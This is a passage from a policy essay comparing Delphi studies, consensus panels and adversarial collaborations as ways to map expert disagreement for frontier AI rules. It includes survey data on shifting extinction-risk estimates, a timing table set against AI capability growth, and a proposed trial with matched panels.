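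She can also ask each camp what the rule should do if events fall outside both forecasts. A trigger tied to a measurement works even if nobody on the panel expected it to be met. For example, if a rule requires extra testing once a model passes a certain test of dangerous capability, the duty starts the day the model passes, even if both camps expected that to happen years later.

The scores don't show whom to trust about the larger risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. The experts did better on AI benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the full set of questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example, and the experts were more so about the price of clean hydrogen. The next large batch of questions will be settled in 2030, too late to inform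 the rules that legislatures are writing now.

### Who changes their mind

Disagreement mapping also has to affect somebody's thinking to improve a rule. The 2023 adversarial collaboration hardly changed the views of its participants, who knew the subject well by the end. Newcomers' views may change much more easily.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes on why very advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent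 disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

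The other participant had heard nothing about the subject before. People who already knew more changed their estimates less. Newcomers and experts had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

The audience heard from one advocate, and no one on stage was assigned to defend the opposite view. The people who came to hear about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already had high estimates. There was no control group, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers. Two experts changed their minds, which is too few to show a trend.

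Even so, the pattern is a reason for concern about how legislators learn. Most of them are closer to the newcomers than to the experts, and an hour with one persuasive person can leave a newcomer both more worried and more certain. A persuasive skeptic might have the opposite effect, though Kestin and Soares didn't test that. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who heard a single advocate became no more accurate. A legislative committee that hears from an expert two months before it hears from a critic may form its view before the critic speaks. A map that presents both cases together is probably more useful to the committee than to the experts who helped write it.

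### Cost and speed

A good map can also be published too late to inform the rules. The policy Delphi by Ojanen and colleagues took 20 months from the first questionnaire, in April 2024, to publication, while the study by Saeri and colleagues took nine.

AI models keep improving while these exercises run. METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), estimated that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The last column below applies that rate to the time each exercise took. Progress may have been slower when some of these exercises began, so the column shows how much time horizons would grow during a similar exercise that began now, if the rate held.

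| Exercise | Method | Start to publication | Growth in time horizons over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy on an AI assistant, on Remesh | Bridging-based ranking | 2 weeks | 1.1 times |
| UN panel's preliminary report | Consensus panel | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| California's working group | Consensus panel with published criticisms | 9 months | 5.7 times |
| Saeri and colleagues | Delphi | 9 months | 5.7 times |
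| European code of practice | Expert chairs with public drafts | 10 months | 6.9 times |
| Ojanen and colleagues | Policy Delphi | 20 months | 47 times |

The table doesn't show that mapping is slower than seeking consensus. Most of the delay in the two Delphi studies came after the experts finished. The European questionnaires took about nine weeks, and analysis, writing and publication took the remaining year and a half. An official who commissioned the study could have read the answers in the summer of 2024. A three-round policy Delphi with 15 weeks of questionnaires takes about as long as one doubling if the organisers hand over the results at once and write the journal article later.

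Some answers also go out of date faster than others. A panel's estimate of what models can do may be useless after 20 months, but its members' views on whether developers or users should pay for damage probably won't have changed much. It makes sense to ask about values early and to ask about capabilities again just before the vote.

The time and money required are harder to compare. The Remesh process cost about $10,000 a run, and the 2023 adversarial collaboration took roughly 1,200 hours of its participants' time, not counting staff time. If 24 experts each spent an hour on each of three questionnaires, a policy Delphi would take only 72 hours of their time, though the organisers would need far more than that to sort the comments. Seeking consensus also takes considerable resources. Coglianese reported that negotiated rulemaking used more of everyone's resources than the ordinary procedure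 did.

### The cases and the four tests

The table below applies the four tests of a better-informed rule. Only the last three rows are rules for frontier AI. The other rows show whether the exercise gave a rule-maker what they needed to write a rule that would pass.

| Case | Live options | Premises held up | Value choices stated | What would change it | Known effect on a frontier AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
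| International AI Safety Report | No, policy advice was outside its remit | Partly, new results overtook one view before publication | Mostly left out | Partly, it explains what experts' expectations depend on | Unknown |
| European policy Delphi | Partly, hardly anyone from industry | Unknown | Partly | No | None known |
| MIT's Delphi | No, it didn't ask which measures would work | Unknown until 2030 | Partly, but mixed with facts | No | None known |
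| RAND's Delphi | Yes, 11 categories of measures | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| 2023 adversarial collaboration | No, it asked for forecasts | Unknown until 2030 or later | No | Yes, in detail | None known |
| Anthropic's public constitution, on Polis | Partly, divisive statements left out | Unknown | No | No | None, but it trained a model |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly, but no reason given for dropping audits | Unknown | Partly, it spares small companies openly | Partly, yearly advice but no trigger | Is a rule |
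| European code of practice | Yes, in successive drafts | Unknown | Partly, discrimination left to each developer | Unknown | Is a rule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Partly, two rival texts | Unknown, not yet in force | Unknown | Unknown | Is a rule |

Someone else could reasonably grade several of these entries one step higher or lower. The table also favours cases with better public records, because a legislature that considered every option in private would get "unknown".

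The column on premises, the hardest test to fake, is nearly empty because the rules are too new.

SB 53 and the European code do fairly well on live options without a mapping procedure, because their makers published drafts and let people object. A government that can't afford a policy Delphi might get much of the benefit by doing the same, provided it also publishes the objections with some indication of who made them.

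The weakest part of the rules is their account of what would change them. The adversarial collaboration did best on this point, so if disagreement mapping can improve frontier AI rules, this is a likely place.

### A trial with matched panels

An agency could test the methods against each other without waiting for a legislature to adopt one. Suppose it has ten open questions about frontier AI, such as when incident reports should be due or how much computing power should trigger a safety test. It would need 200 experts, 20 for each question, which is fewer than the number who answered MIT's survey.

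1. For each question, every expert declares their interests and privately writes down a first answer.
2. The organisers pair people with similar jobs and similar first answers. A coin toss sends one of each pair to a consensus panel of ten and the other to a policy Delphi of ten.
3. Both panels get the same briefing, the same budget and 15 weeks.
4. Each panel's report goes to a legal drafter who has seen nothing else on the question. The drafter writes a clause, gives reasons for it and lists the facts it depends on.
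5. Graders who don't know which method lies behind a clause score it on the four tests.

Before the panels meet, someone outside the trial should list the live options and the strongest known objections from consultation responses, then seal the list. The graders can later count how many of those options and objections reached the drafter. They can judge the value choices and the conditions for change from the text immediately, but they should wait a year before checking the facts. Drafters would also take a short quiz on the best argument against their own clause, because they may not have noticed an objection that was in the report.

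Each question gives one comparison between two matched panels. If the methods were equally good, one of them would win at least nine of the ten comparisons only about 2% of the time, so a result like that would be convincing. A score of seven to three would prove little, since luck produces a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Ten questions are therefore enough to detect only a large difference between the methods.

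A third drafter for each question should receive only the ordinary consultation responses. If that drafter's clauses score as well as the others, neither kind of panel was worth the money. At $150 an hour for 15 hours each, the experts alone would cost $450,000.

The people who run each panel should believe in its method, because a consensus panel run half-heartedly would make the policy Delphi look better by comparison. One of the consensus-building pilots that Bommasani wants NeurIPS to run could serve as the consensus panel, and supporters of the policy Delphi could run the other. Both teams would agree on the scoring beforehand and publish together, which would make the trial itself an adversarial collaboration.

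If a question depends on a fact testable within 15 weeks, the organisers could add an adversarial collaboration with three people from each side and an arbiter. Bridging-based ranking needs far more people per question, so it would require a separate sample, and its results would be harder to compare.

A trial like this leaves out the lobbying that a real bill attracts. It also leaves out one of the main advantages of consensus, the political weight of a text that everyone has signed. The agency could get some idea of that weight by showing legislative staff both clauses, with the names of each one's supporters, and asking which they could get through a committee.
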